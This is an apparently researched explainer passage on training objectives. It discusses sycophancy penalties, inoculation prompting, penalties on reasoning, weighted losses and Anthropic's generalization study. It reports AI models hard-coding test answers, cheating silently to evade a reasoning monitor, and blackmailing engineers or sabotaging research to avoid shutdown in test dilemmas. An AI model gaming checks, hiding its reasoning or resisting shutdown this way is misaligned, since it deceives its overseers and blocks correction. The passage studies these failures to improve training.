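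When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on how strongly developers optimize. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing answers score 2, the rest score 0, and all corrections score 0.5. No penalty is needed at β = 1, but a penalty of 1.04 is needed at β = 5, because the few high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It guarantees much less, because it only keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. In the earlier mixture, where the reward favored agreement on 35% of prompts, a penalty of about 0.045 is enough to do this at β = 5. The model would still agree 81% of the time on that 35%, but it would agree less often on the other prompts,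 which brings the average down.

Both versions need a program that detects agreement during training. Agreement is hard to detect because people often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can support a false belief by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its errors, so the new optimum could include flattery that the detector misses. Their evidence that such penalties work comes from an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman, which reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when choosing the best of several answers.

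### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Two research groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. Developers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a base model on programming solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. In some runs, they added to the training prompts a request for code that would pass only that test. Given ordinary prompts afterward, the models from those runs wrote correct programs more often and hard-coded answers less often than models trained without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned useful things from the hard-coded examples, such as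 correct syntax.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model learned to write insecure code but showed much less of the broad misbehavior that such training usually causes.

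The lowest loss on these examples requires the model to misbehave when asked, but a model that misbehaved whether or not it was asked would fit them equally well. Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of answering in Spanish. If it would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the gradient on a Spanish example is −0.99. If a request for Spanish raises that to 95%, the gradient is only −0.05, so the push toward Spanish is about a twentieth as strong.

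The method works by weakening the push toward the unwanted behavior during training, so the wording of the instruction matters. To prevent sycophancy on mathematics problems, Wichers and colleagues told the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training generally worked better, so developers can test them beforehand to choose among them. But the base model in the programming experiment ignored all the candidate instructions before training, so this test could not rank them.

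Inoculated models can still misbehave after release. Tan and colleagues found that telling a model "You write insecure code" could bring back the broad misbehavior, even though that prompt had not appeared in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites later findings that inoculation only partially protects against cheating in reinforcement learning. It also cites findings that part of the effect comes from training with a fixed prompt and then removing it, whatever the prompt says.

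*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a version that also includes clean examples. Examples of the unwanted behavior are paired with prompts that request it, while clean examples are paired with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or requests for the opposite. This does change the optimum, because the model must now behave well on ordinary prompts like those in the training data to reach the lowest loss. But developers must be able to tell which examples are clean, and they may not if the unwanted behavior is a mistake they also make.

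### When a penalty hides the behavior

Changing the objective can also make the unwanted behavior harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. Developers might also penalize any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point more than an honest solution, and a model loses c points for mentioning it. Taking the shortcut openly then earns 1 − c more than honest work, but taking it silently still earns the full extra point. However large c is, the reward optimum is to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

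Google found this effect in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes there. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

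- Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the 61% drop in wording would have thought the model was cheating much less.

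In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but not that it caused the extra cheating, since any reward that cheating can raise might lead to more cheating.

A model can avoid a penalty on a sign of bad behavior by hiding the sign. The penalty reduces the behavior itself only if behaving well is easier or earns more reward than hiding the sign. A penalty based on an imperfect agreement detector has the same weakness.

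### When adding human costs to the loss backfires

An objective can also have the right optimum and still be a poor one to train on. For a doctor reading chest X-rays, missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm. Developers often build this difference into the loss, for example by giving errors on real cases 99 times the weight of errors on healthy patients. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training on the ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterward.

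If a patient's true probability of pneumonia is q, the weighted loss is lowest when the model outputs

99q / (1 + 98q)

For a patient with a 10% probability, that is 92%. A model trained on the ordinary loss should output 10%, which developers can put into the same formula to get 92%. With perfect learning, the two methods give identical results.

In practice, the second method did better, even when Autor and colleagues judged both by the weighted loss. For pneumonia, it did better in every run and after every pass through the data. Both methods reached their best results within the first ten passes, so Autor and colleagues do not think underfitting explains the difference. They found the same problem with a different type of network on CIFAR images.

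They explain that a loss determines both which prediction is best given the model's information and how much the model benefits from learning more. The weights correct the first effect but can weaken the second. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 50% probability of pneumonia, then learns to divide them into two equal groups with probabilities of 20% and 80%. This lowers the ordinary loss by 28% but the weighted loss by only 15%, because the weighted model already outputs 99% for the undivided group.

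Building human costs into the loss can therefore backfire when a model learns imperfectly and the costs are very unequal. Evidence from two applications is not enough to tell how common this is. The remedy also requires usable probabilities from the model, which are easier to get for a diagnosis than for a chatbot's long answer. Still, like the earlier experiment with resets of the KL penalty, the result suggests that comparing objectives' optima is not enough to choose between them.

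### Do better objectives change behavior in new situations?

Even an objective that produces good behavior in training may not produce it elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example answers and measured how often it then misbehaved in such tests.

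| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The second row shows that good examples alone can have limited effect. Every example showed an AI refusing to do something very similar to the misbehavior being tested, yet misbehavior fell by only a third. Examples that explained the reasons for refusing reduced it far more.

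The advice data was the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It still matched the best result with a 28th of the text, and the model trained on it did best on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. The quality of the data mattered a lot. Misbehavior rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act).

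Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Like the penalty on written reasoning, this kind of training can remove a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

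Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think Claude 4 misbehaved mainly because its safety training was almost entirely ordinary conversations, so when it had to act by itself with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from human text, including stories about dangerous AIs. On this account, the objective left the model's behavior in those situations unspecified rather than rewarding blackmail, and the stories helped because they changed what the model fell back on.

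These results show that better-chosen training data can change behavior well beyond the situations it covers. They don't show that it usually does, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and highlighted the methods that generalized best. Developers who change an objective therefore need to test the model in situations unlike those in its training, and to keep some of those tests out of training.
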